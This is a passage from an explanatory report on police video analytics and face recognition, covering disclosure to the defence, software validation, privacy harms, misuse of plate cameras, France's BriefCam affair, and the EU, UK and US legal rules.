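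The other set comes from an Ohio case, State v. Castagnola, and concerns conclusions that an officer presents as facts. The more relevant a conclusion is to probable cause, and the more complicated the reasoning behind it, the more important it is that the judge sees that reasoning. Turning a "likely match" into "an identification" seems to qualify on both counts, because the match supplied the suspect's name and depended on the choice of still, the software's ranking and somebody's selection from the results.

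By April 2026 prosecutors were appealing a second time, so the trial judge had evidently excluded the evidence again. That appeal was still pending in June, according to Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026). The first appeal therefore left open whether police in Ohio can hide a face search from the judge who issues a warrant.

### What the defence needs to see

A New Jersey appeals court dealt with disclosure more directly in State v. Arteaga (2023). After an armed robbery at a shop, the state's intelligence centre searched for the robber's face and found no match. Local police then sent the footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective identified Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses picked him from sets of photographs. His lawyers asked for details of the search, but the trial judge denied the request.

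A New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose details of the software that had led police to Arteaga, a robbery suspect. It reasoned that the software was new and untested in the state's courts, so nobody could tell whether the details would help him until his lawyers had seen them. They might support an argument that somebody else was the robber or that police had investigated badly. The decision binds only New Jersey's courts, but its reasoning applies wherever a witness has identified somebody whom software found first.

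In the convenience store case, an expert for the defence would need:

- **The original video file and a note of the recorder's clock error.** The expert can check when the robber appeared and whether police overlooked a better frame.
- **The probe image and every edited version of it.** These show whether someone cropped, brightened or sharpened the face before the search.
- **The whole candidate list, in order.** If the accused was ninth, as Robert Williams was in Detroit, the eight people above him are possible alternative suspects.
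- **The scores.** An accused man who scored 0.81 when the next candidate scored 0.80 hardly stood out.
- **The software version and settings.** With these, the expert can repeat the search and look up the error rates at that threshold.
- **The search log.** If four stills of the robber returned nobody plausible and a fifth returned the accused, the failed searches are relevant too.

A search by clothing or vehicle needs similar records, including the filters that officers chose and the cameras they left out.

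Candidate lists can be long. Hoodline, citing a local television station, reports that one shoplifting search in a Cleveland suburb produced 284 leads. Handing over such a list shows strangers the photographs of many innocent people, and software companies may object to revealing how their products work. A judge can address both concerns by letting only the defence's lawyers and expert see the material.

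Police also have to keep the records. In a model policy, the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet tells forces to retain them under the rules on exculpatory evidence (evidence that helps the accused). In England and Wales, prosecutors must disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence. The College of Policing's *CCTV* (2024) counts footage as relevant if it shows that police arrested the wrong person, or if it doesn't show someone whom a witness placed there.

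### Testing software on footage like that in the case

To validate software, police must test whether it is accurate enough for a particular job. A court should ask how often the software fails on similar footage at the setting police used, and whether another examiner can repeat the result.

The Kentucky model policy allows only face recognition algorithms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has evaluated. It also requires a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, but leaves the percentage blank for each force to fill in. An algorithm could pass on good photographs and still be unreliable on a face 19 pixels wide. A test for the convenience store robbery should use stills from similar cameras at night, including some of people who are not in the gallery.

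The size of the test matters too. If software makes no false matches in 50 searches, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

Repeating a face search a year later may give a different list of candidates, even with the same still and settings, because police will have added and deleted photographs. The force needs to save the original results and record which version of the database it searched. Otherwise an expert cannot tell whether the software or the photographs caused the difference.

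### Forensic standards for video in England and Wales

The Forensic Science Regulator sets quality standards for forensic work in criminal cases in England and Wales. The first statutory code took effect in October 2023, and a second version replaced it in October 2025. A court can take a breach of the code into account, but it does not automatically make evidence inadmissible.

The code covers the retrieval and processing of CCTV, whoever does it. According to the College of Policing, officers must complete basic training before they retrieve any footage. Only specialist units accredited to ISO 17025, an international standard for laboratories, may do more advanced work. The College also tells officers never to change the proportions of a picture, because a stretched face can prevent a correct identification.

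Small mistakes in retrieval can affect an alibi. When the clocks go back in autumn, some recorders repeat an hour, so footage recorded an hour apart can show the same time, such as 1.30 a.m. A man filmed at a bus stop during one of those hours might have no alibi for the other. Officers must therefore state any difference between the recorder's clock and the real time in their report and witness statement.

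Accreditation shows that a unit is competent in particular methods. It shows how often a search product matches the wrong person only if those methods include the product and the unit has tested it on comparable footage.

### Proving identity without the software's score

Prosecutors rarely need to present a face search as evidence, because they have other ways to argue that the defendant is the person on the CCTV. The Court of Appeal for England and Wales described four in Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 2002. The jury can compare a clear picture with the defendant. Someone who knows the defendant well can recognise him. A witness who has spent a long time studying the footage can compare it with photographs of him, and so can an expert in facial comparison.

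Facial comparison experts usually compare features one by one, such as the ears, hairline and any scars. For each difference, they consider whether the angle, light or compression could explain it. In R v Atkins (2009), the English Court of Appeal allowed an expert to state how strongly the comparison supported the claim that two pictures showed the same man, although there was no database to show how common his features were. A picture in which the face is 19 pixels wide may be unsuitable for comparison.

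The value of a resemblance also depends on how police found the suspect. Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of this resemblance if it is the same man / chance of it if it is a different man

Suppose a resemblance this close appears in 60 per cent of comparisons of the same man and 0.2 per cent of comparisons of two random men. It is then 300 times as likely if the two images show the same man. If a number plate led police to the suspect, the resemblance is strong support for his being the robber. But if police searched 19 million photographs for a face like the robber's, about 38,000 strangers (0.2 per cent) would resemble him this closely, so it is no surprise that the search found one. An expert who reports "strong support" without allowing for the search could seriously mislead a jury.

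The expert should compare the two faces before learning that software had already matched them, since knowing this could influence the comparison. The expert can then learn about the search before the court hears how much weight to give the result.

### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

American courts usually assess the reliability of scientific evidence when an expert presents it. A party might avoid that assessment by offering a machine's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707, which the federal courts' rule-makers published for comment in August 2025, would apply Rule 702, the standard for expert testimony, to such output if the same evidence would have to meet that standard when a witness presented it. Rule 702 requires sufficient data and a reliable method that has been reliably applied to the facts. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments.

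No federal court was applying the rule in late 2026. It was published as a proposal in August 2025, so under the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027, even if it passed every remaining stage.

If prosecutors gave a jury a map of the robber's route that software had drawn from 40 cameras, Rule 707 would require them to show that the method was reliable. The rule probably would not have changed what happened to Osorio, Tolbert or Arteaga, because it concerns evidence at trial. Judges in Washington state could already exclude evidence from unproven methods under the older Frye test, as one did with the enhanced video in Washington v. Puloka. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would apply before trial, by limiting the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

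### When an officer has watched the clip

Police can argue that the software's reliability does not matter once an officer has watched the clip, because the software only finds the footage, and the officer and the jury can see for themselves what it shows. In Tolbert's case, detectives compared the shop's stills with other pictures of him to verify the match.

The argument is convincing when the clip is clear and the fact is easy to see. If software finds a van and anyone can read BD51 SMR on its plate, the court does not need to know how the software found it. The same is true of a jacket with a visible, distinctive tear.

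An officer's confirmation of a search result is much weaker evidence when it rests on judging whether two people look alike, because the software has already selected for resemblance and knowing its result can sway the officer. In England and Wales, a code of practice under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act addresses part of this problem. When police show footage to someone who might recognise a suspect, they must record what they told the viewer beforehand.

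Software can also affect how much an officer learns from the footage. English courts may let an officer who has studied a video at length give evidence about who appears in it. In R v Clare and Peach (1995), a constable had watched a recording of football violence about 40 times. An officer who watches only the clips that software selected may know those clips just as well, but will not have seen anyone who appears only in the rest of the footage.

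Those people may include the real robber. In the earlier clothing-search example, the software returned 409 of 20,000 tracks. An officer could watch all 409 carefully and describe them honestly in court, even if the robber was in one of the 19,591 tracks that nobody had opened. Cross-examining the officer about the clips would not reveal this. The defence would need the search log to find out which footage police had not watched, and enough time and money to watch it.

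## Privacy risks and legal limits

Almost everyone in the footage from the convenience store robbery had nothing to do with the crime. Of the roughly 720,000 objects in the index, perhaps 40 show the robber. The rest show shoppers, commuters, schoolchildren and passing cars. The software has stored the colour of the people's clothes, and when each person or car passed and in which direction.

### What changes when footage becomes searchable

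Street cameras have filmed people for decades, but hardly anyone watched the recordings. In United States v. Jones (2012), a case about a GPS tracker on a car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following one woman through a month of footage from the 40 cameras could take officers up to 28,800 hours, or 720 working weeks, so nobody would do it just to learn her routine. Once software has indexed the footage, one officer could enter her picture and start checking results the same morning.

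Police can track someone without seeing their face. They may be able to follow a person for a day by their coat, or for years by their car. Liberty, a British civil liberties group, points out that gait recognition works when a face is covered and from further away than face matching. Gait recognition is still unreliable, as the *GaitFace* test showed.

An unnamed track can also be linked to a person quite easily, because most people go home at night and the track can show where they live. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people, which showed the hour of each call and the nearest mast. Four such points were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. The figure doesn't transfer directly to CCTV, because a town's cameras cover fewer places than its phone masts, but few people share both a home and a workplace, so a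 track that shows both could still identify someone.

Plate cameras already produce records like this. In a lawsuit against the city of Norfolk, Virginia, court filings showed that its 176 Flock Safety cameras had logged one resident's car 526 times in about four and a half months, or roughly four times a day, although he was not a suspect in anything.

Tracking errors make the intrusion on privacy worse. If the software adds a stranger's visit to a clinic or a mosque to a person's recorded route, the police hold a false record that the person cannot correct.

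### People who were only passing

In September 2025, Chrisanna Elser drove through the small town of Bow Mar, Colorado, at about the time someone stole a parcel from a doorstep there. Flock cameras had recorded her truck, and a police sergeant came to her home and accused her of the theft. He told her that nobody could enter or leave the town without the police knowing. Elser collected footage from her truck's own cameras to show where she had been, and the police withdrew her summons.

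She became a suspect because she was in the index and roughly matched the search. The same is true of the 400 or so strangers returned by the clothing search in the earlier example. An officer will dismiss most of them at a glance, but they will all have been briefly part of a criminal investigation, and none will ever hear about it. Police could reduce this effect by deleting the index when the enquiry ends and keeping only the original footage and confirmed sightings. That would stop officers from reusing an index made for a robbery enquiry to look for somebody else.

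### How long footage and photographs stay searchable

A retention limit determines how far back police can search. The limits for data about people not suspected of anything vary enormously.

| Records | Usual limit |
|---|---|
| Plate readings in New Hampshire | 3 minutes |
| Plate readings in Virginia | 21 days |
| Aerial pictures in Baltimore's 2020 trial | 45 days |
| Plate readings in the UK's national database | 12 months |

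Police in both New Hampshire and Britain can use plate readers to spot a stolen car as it passes. British police can also use them to reconstruct where someone drove last week, which New Hampshire's police can't do.

Police keep custody photographs for much longer. In 2012 the High Court in London ruled in favour of a woman and a 12-year-old boy whom the Metropolitan Police had arrested but who were never prosecuted. It found that the force's policy of keeping their photographs breached their right to private life, and said the force should change the policy within months. The Home Office responded five years later with a review that let people without convictions ask for their photographs to be deleted, but few people know they can ask. Police said they could not delete the photographs automatically because the systems holding them were not linked to records of case outcomes.

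Liberty says the Police National Database still holds millions of unlawfully stored images of people never charged with an offence. Its figure is hard to check for the same reason the images are hard to delete. The images remain in the gallery for every face search a force runs, so a man arrested by mistake in 2009 could appear on the candidate list for this robbery. Scotland removes such images, as described earlier, so a police force can do it.

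In Gaughran v. United Kingdom (2020), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that police in Northern Ireland could not keep a convicted drink-driver's photograph, fingerprints and DNA profile indefinitely. One reason was that police could now use face recognition on the photograph.

### New purposes and other agencies

In 2024 it emerged that police had been running face searches on the passport database, which holds photographs people supplied so that they could travel. POST says it has images of more than 45 million people. That is over twice as many as the custody collection, and most of the people in it have never been arrested. Searching it could help police identify a robber with no record, who wouldn't be among the custody photographs, but a larger gallery also contains more strangers who look like him. The Home Office has consulted on when police should be able to search other government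 databases, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework*.

Police forces in the United States often introduce plate cameras to find stolen cars and violent offenders. The Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained logs of more than 12 million searches that agencies ran on Flock's network between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that over 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with political protests. Some of these searches may have concerned real crimes at a protest, but for others the agencies gave no reason beyond the protest itself.

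Sharing between agencies gives the people who agreed to collect the data even less control over how it is used. In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. Some of the cameras were in Illinois and Washington, where abortion is legal. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Documents released later showed that his deputies had opened a "death investigation" concerning the foetus and had asked prosecutors about charging her.

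The towns that owned those cameras had settings that let other agencies search, so one query reached all of them, although the towns had not decided to help with such an investigation. Illinois had passed a law against sharing plate data for abortion or immigration enforcement, but in August 2025 its Secretary of State said an audit had found that Flock gave US border officials access to Illinois data. Flock then paused its federal pilot programmes.

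Sundberg (2026) reports in *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities* that reviewers in Seattle found federal access to data from the transport department's traffic cameras. The reviewers also found that the police centre was streaming traffic cameras without authorisation.

### Officers who search for their own reasons

The police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, used Flock license plate cameras 228 times over about four months in 2023 to follow his former girlfriend and her new partner. The system required a reason for each search, so he gave reasons such as a missing child or a drug investigation. He resigned and lost his police certification. In November 2025, Georgia state investigators arrested the police chief of Braselton on charges of using plate cameras to stalk and harass people.

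Police officers misused databases long before plate cameras existed, but the cameras also give them a person's current location. An officer could already look up an ex-partner's registered address in a vehicle register, and can now search a plate network to find out where she parked last night.

Both men were chiefs, which is a problem for any safeguard that depends on a supervisor's approval.

### Whose streets have the cameras

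In 2010, residents of two mainly Muslim areas of Birmingham discovered that police had surrounded their neighbourhoods with 218 cameras, including many plate readers and 72 hidden cameras. A counter-terrorism fund had paid for the scheme, though the police had presented it as a way to reduce ordinary crime. After protests, the force never switched the cameras on and later removed them.

Axios' *Seattle expands real-time surveillance tools* (2025) quotes a resident who made a similar complaint, telling the city council that if surveillance meant safety, the cameras would be going up in Ballard, Wallingford and Queen Anne instead of the Chinatown-International District. City leaders had chosen areas they called hot spots. Putting cameras where crimes happen is reasonable, and people there are also more likely to be victims.

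But errors then harm the same people. If one district has four times as many cameras as another, its residents appear in about four times as many tracks, and a search that wrongly returns 2 per cent of strangers will wrongly return about four times as many of those residents. Where the face software also makes more false matches for the group that lives there, as the British software did for Black women, the two effects multiply.

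### What the Seattle auditors found

Seattle's Real Time Crime Center opened in May 2025. Officers use it both in real time and to review recordings. The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, published an audit of the centre on 9 November 2026. *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* (Barnett, 2026) describes the audit in detail.

More than 500 cameras feed the centre directly, and the owners of about 900 others have agreed to provide footage on request. The city's inspector general had already counted more than 1,300 cameras, more than earlier reports had suggested, according to KIRO 7's *New report finds Seattle police camera network larger than previously reported* (2026). The software, Axon's Fusus, combines the footage with police databases.

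Seattle bars its police from using face recognition, but they can search for objects, including vehicles, purses and clothes of a particular colour. Officers told the auditors that a test search for a person in a grey shirt and grey trousers had found a pigeon.

The auditors made 19 recommendations. One was to stop keeping some camera footage indefinitely, and another concerned AI searches that the system did not log (FOX 13 Seattle, *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video*, 2026). *Audit Recommends New Guardrails for Seattle Police Surveillance Tools* (Gaitán, 2026) reports that some privacy protections and some retention practices relied on informal procedures instead of written policy. The auditors also wanted a public dashboard showing how police use the centre. They took no position on whether the city should expand it.

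The auditors' most ambitious proposal was to require a judge's warrant before police go back through footage to track where someone went, which the auditors regard as a search of the person. Police could still view footage from cameras covering a crime scene without a warrant. They could also track someone without one in an emergency, for example to prevent injury, an escape or the destruction of evidence.

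Max Isaacs of the Policing Project acknowledged that the police would find this hard to accept, but argued that it would not impede investigations because officers with a good reason can always ask a judge. That is a little too optimistic, because asking a judge takes time, and in the convenience store robbery the detectives might need to do it before they know which streets matter. Still, they would have strong grounds, since a robbery has certainly happened and nearby cameras probably recorded the robber's escape. The rule would mainly stop searches that an officer could not justify to a judge. It would also depend on officers telling the judge the whole story, which the detective in Tolbert's case did not do.

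The next day, Mayor Katie Wilson decided to turn on more cameras. She said the city would spend several months working through the recommendations, including how long police can keep video and who can see it, according to KIRO 7's *Mayor Wilson moves forward with turning on Seattle police cameras* (2026). She also said the city would shut the camera system down for at least 60 days if it received a law enforcement request for data that it could not legally refuse. PubliCola reports that her plan left out the warrant requirement, and that when a reporter asked why, she said Seattle police did not use the centre for that kind of tracking. But Barnett reports that the auditors found officers going back through footage to follow suspects.

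### The case for searching

Supporters of these tools can argue that software protects bystanders, because it has no curiosity about them and leaves officers with less footage to watch. In the earlier clothing search, an officer would watch only about 2 per cent of the tracks. Without software, an officer looking for the same man would have to watch everyone, including a couple arguing and a woman leaving a clinic.

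The comparison is fair when police would otherwise have watched the footage, but often they would not have. Police would not watch 400 hours of video to investigate a stolen bicycle, but a detective might run a search that takes ten minutes. If software makes each search less intrusive but police run a hundred times as many, people may lose privacy overall.

The burglary in Barrow and the assaults in Scotland show real benefits to investigations. Police1's *Seattle PD’s RTCC aids 600+ incidents in first few months* reports that, according to Seattle's officials, the centre had supported more than 600 incidents in its first months and was helping with 90 investigations. "Supported" could mean anything from finding a gunman to confirming that a road was clear, so the count gives little indication of how many cases the cameras solved.

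Footage can also clear people. A search might have found the man at the bus stop whose alibi the police doubted. This is a good argument against very short retention, since a system that deletes everything after three minutes also deletes evidence that could support an alibi. One answer is to keep footage from around a reported crime, make it available to both sides, and delete the rest. But police don't always look for evidence that clears a suspect, and in Bow Mar, Elser had to find it.

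Access logs should make it possible to tell which side of the argument is right. A useful log would record who searched, for whom, in which case, with which filters and how many clips the officer opened. Seattle's system did not log some AI searches, and inspectors in England and Wales found that forces did not always record face searches. Flock's logs were better, but it was outside reporters who used them to uncover the Texas search, after public records requests.

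Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 required police systems to record the reason each time someone consulted or disclosed personal data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed this requirement, partly on the argument that a dishonest officer would not enter the real reason. The Kansas case supports that argument, but it also shows that even a false reason is useful, because an investigator can check, for example, whether a child was really missing.

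Audits have to be designed to find misuse. Suppose officers run 10,000 searches a year and 20 are improper. An auditor who checks 500 at random has about a 36 per cent chance of missing all 20. Looking for patterns, such as one officer searching repeatedly for the same plate without a case number, would work better. The chief's 228 searches would have stood out within a week or two.

### The BriefCam affair in France

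On 14 November 2023, the investigative news organisation Disclose reported that French police had secretly used BriefCam's software since 2015. It said officers used the software's face recognition without judicial oversight, which would have been illegal. The interior minister announced an internal inquiry three days later, and the data protection authority, the CNIL, began its own.

The ministry's inspectorates reported first, in February 2024. In *Usage de logiciels d’analyse vidéo*, Duthe, Girault and colleagues (2024) concluded that police needed such software because they could no longer get through the volume of video without it. But the inspectors found that the police and the gendarmerie, a military force that polices much of rural France, had bought it piecemeal and without formally establishing what they needed. Only 57 licences were operational. Officers had used the software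 so rarely that its value for money was in question, and the inspectors attributed the low use mainly to officers not knowing the software existed.

The inspectors found that police had used BriefCam's software only on recordings and only in criminal investigations. They learned of only one case in which officers had switched on face recognition, and it had not led to a suspect. The software did not include face recognition when the police first bought it. BriefCam added the function in November 2018 without the ministry asking for it. The inspectors thought it was of limited use because people who commit serious crimes tend to cover their faces.

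The figure of one is hard to assess, because the software deleted its logs after 365 days and the logs did not show which functions an officer had used. The inspectors therefore relied on what the units told them, and said they were certain of the units' good faith. The inspectors also worked for the ministry they were investigating. Disclose's picture of widespread face recognition looks exaggerated, since there were 57 licences and the software was little used for any purpose. But the figure of one includes only cases that officers admitted to, and there may have been others.

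The inspectors were more critical of the legal position. Under French law, a magistrate must authorise the use of software that connects evidence in criminal cases, and the case file must mention that use. The ministry took eight years to decide that these rules applied to BriefCam. During those years, police could have identified a defendant with BriefCam without the file showing it.

The CNIL visited a Paris police unit and a gendarmerie intelligence unit in May 2024 and ruled that November. According to its *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024), police had to send the CNIL a declaration of compliance and an assessment of the risks to people's rights before using such software. The table shows when they did so. Système V is a similar program the French state developed for itself, and Axiom and Physical Analyzer are tools for digital evidence.

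| Service and software | In use since | Declaration sent | Risk assessment sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| National police, BriefCam | 2015 | December 2023 | January 2024 |
| Gendarmerie intelligence unit, BriefCam | 2018 | October 2024 | October 2024 |
| Gendarmerie, Système V | 2021 | 20 November 2023 | 23 November 2023 |
| Paris police, Système V | 2021 | 30 October 2023 | 22 November 2023 |
| Paris police, Axiom and Physical Analyzer | Not given | None | None |

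Only one of these documents reached the CNIL before Disclose published its story. The CNIL also thought police had probably not always obtained a magistrate's authorisation, because they hadn't realised they needed one. It rejected the claim that trials are exempt from the duty to assess risks.

The gendarmes told the CNIL that they had used the face function once, after the riots of summer 2023. They said it searched for similar appearance rather than recognising faces, since it worked even with a picture of someone's back. The CNIL examined an internal document that seemed to contradict them, and ruled that the search was illegal face recognition. It also found the ministry at fault for leaving the function available in the software, which some suppliers delivered with the function switched on. The CNIL preferred a version without the function. Otherwise, it wanted an administrator to disable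 the function and an automatic alert if anyone switched it back on.

The CNIL issued a reprimand and a formal notice to comply. It cannot fine the French state for its own data processing. By then the gendarmerie had removed BriefCam, although the ministry's inspectors had recommended that both forces keep using it until Système V was ready.

Two official inquiries give different dates for when police acquired the illegal face function. The CNIL dates its arrival in the gendarmerie's copy to a 2022 update, whereas the inspectors date its release to 2018. Both could be right if the gendarmes installed the update late. Axon has promised Seattle that it will leave new surveillance features off by default. If it keeps that promise, an update would not turn on such a function automatically.

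### The EU's authorisation rule, and its delay

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans police from using biometric data to identify people in public places in real time, with exceptions. The ban has applied since February 2025. Article 26(10) sets a weaker rule for recorded footage. Police who use software to search it for a particular suspect or convicted person must get authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. They can ask beforehand or within 48 hours of starting. If refused, they must stop the search and delete the data.

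The rule has a large exception. Police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If the robbery had happened in Lyon, comparing the robber's face with custody photographs would probably fall under this exception. Detectives would need authorisation later if they knew who he was and wanted to search the city's recordings for his face. A judge may therefore never review the most common type of police face search, which led to the wrongful arrests described earlier.

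Every search must be targeted and linked to an offence, a threat or a missing person. Police may not make a decision that harms someone based solely on the software's output, and they must record each use in the case file.

None of this is in force yet. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include this rule. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for biometric systems now apply from 2 December 2027. As first adopted, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems they already had into compliance.

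During the delay, police must still follow national law and a 2016 EU directive, which allows them to process biometric data to identify someone only when strictly necessary. The CNIL relied on French legislation based on that directive.

### The law Britain plans

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police face recognition in Britain. Police rely on their general powers, data protection law and human rights law. In R (Bridges) v South Wales Police (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against the force's use of live face recognition, partly because its policies gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. The case did not concern recordings, but the same objection could apply to a force that lets officers search any recording for anyone.

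On 4 November 2026, the government said it would legislate on law enforcement use of biometrics. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises specific powers and duties for the police and an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The body could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force using a technology, though the Home Office expects this only in extreme cases. A statutory code of practice would set out the details. The changes would form part of the Police Reform Bill and apply to England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

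The government said police should use face recognition only when officers believe that wanted people could be present in an area. It had live cameras in mind when it described this main test, which makes sense for a camera van on a high street. The test doesn't help with recordings, because a detective with footage of a robber already knows he was there. A useful test for recordings would cover how serious the crime is, how much footage police search and which photographs they compare it with.

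It is not yet settled whether the law will cover searches by clothing or vehicle. The consultation included a question on whether to cover them, under the name "object recognition". The government's announcement uses the phrase "current and future technologies", and its response uses "similar technologies". These phrases could include a search for a blue jacket, but they don't guarantee it.

In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plan and says Parliament must be able to add other technologies later, especially video analytics. This suggests the law may not cover all of them at the start. He also wants to know how the law will define necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise.

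Campaigners had asked for a broader definition. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, proposed covering any tool that identifies, classifies, matches, monitors or profiles people for law enforcement, however it works. Privacy International (2026) complained that the scope was unclear and that the proposals did not mention gait analysis, although techUK's summary of the same consultation lists it. The ICO's *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) argued for keeping data protection law central. That would leave some protection for whatever the new statute omits, because a clip of an identifiable person is personal data whether police find it by searching for a face or for clothing.

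Scotland's biometrics commissioner has called for a new strategy because AI video analysis has outgrown the country's 2011 framework for CCTV (Liang, 2026, *Scotland’s biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy*).

### When American police need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. American courts traditionally held that people cannot reasonably expect privacy in what they do on a public street, so police could watch or film them without a warrant.

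In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records, with about 101 locations per day. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was a search and that police generally need a warrant for such records. It reasoned that the records let police trace all of a person's movements at almost no cost, including the past movements of people nobody suspected when the data was recorded. The same reasoning seems to apply to a searchable archive of CCTV, but the Court said its decision did not call into question "conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras".

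A federal appeals court applied Carpenter to aerial photographs in Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department (2021). In a 2020 trial programme, planes had photographed about 90 per cent of Baltimore every second for up to 12 hours a day. The images were too coarse to show faces or clothing, and each person appeared as a single dot. But police could follow a dot backwards and forwards in time from a crime and link it to street cameras and plate readers.

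The court ruled by eight votes to seven that using the data was a search that needed a warrant. It rejected the city's argument that the anonymous dots identified nobody, because police could work out whom a dot represented from where it started and ended the day. The Policing Project had audited this programme too and warned of likely "mission creep", according to PubliCola's *What Is the NYU Policing Project* (2026). The decision binds only federal courts in five states, which do not include Washington.

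Plate cameras fall in between. In Commonwealth v. McCarthy (2020), the highest court in Massachusetts decided that four cameras on two bridges revealed too little about a driver to count as a search, but said that enough cameras in enough places would. The Norfolk lawsuit raised the same question about 176 cameras. A judge let the case proceed in 2025, then ruled for the city in January 2026, finding that the cameras did not capture all of the drivers' movements. The plaintiffs' lawyers said they would appeal.

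Police may not need a warrant to record one spot for a long time. In United States v. Tuggle (2021), another federal appeals court ruled that police did not need one to film the outside of a man's home for about 18 months.

Under these decisions, American detectives probably need no warrant to follow the robber across 40 cameras for an evening. They might need one to search a month of citywide footage for the places he visited. Nobody knows at what point between these two cases a warrant becomes necessary, and a city that adds 50 cameras to its network could pass that point without anyone in the police department noticing.

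### Searches that rules on faces don't cover

In American constitutional law, the limits on a search at least depend on the right factor, which is how much of someone's life the search reveals. Most face recognition rules depend instead on how the software finds the person.

| Place | Searching footage by face | Searching footage by clothing |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Only if strictly necessary; some searches will need authorisation from December 2027 | Ordinary data protection rules |
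| France | Illegal in video analysis software | Allowed in criminal cases under a magistrate's control |
| England and Wales | Only if strictly necessary; new law planned | Ordinary data protection rules; place in the new law unsettled |
| Seattle | Banned | Allowed |

The European rules refer to biometric data, which comes from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or walk. A red jacket or a number plate doesn't qualify. Some places regulate plate readers separately, but a search for a white van with a roof rack and a dented door may also fall outside those rules if it never reads the plate, even though it could identify the van as surely as the plate would.

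Re-identification is harder to classify. Its embeddings describe a person's whole appearance, so they usually mix clothing with build and posture. Developers are now training networks to recognise people after they change clothes, which requires the networks to rely more on the body. The better this works, the closer the software comes to biometric identification, though its name and interface may not change. The label can matter a great deal, as when the French gendarmes defended their face search by saying it was really a search for similar appearance.

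Seattle's ban on face recognition has a similar weakness. An officer there can't search for a man's face but can look for his green coat on one camera after another until he reaches his front door, then look up the address to find his name. This is slower than face recognition and more likely to identify the wrong person.

A rule about tracking would cover both methods. The Seattle auditors' warrant would apply however police followed the person, and JUSTICE's definition is also based on what a tool does. Such a rule needs a clear starting point to separate ordinary detective work, such as checking the camera outside the shop, from following a man for a month. The auditors would let police view the crime scene freely, but they would still have to decide whether footage from a second camera, two streets away and five minutes later, counts as part of the scene.
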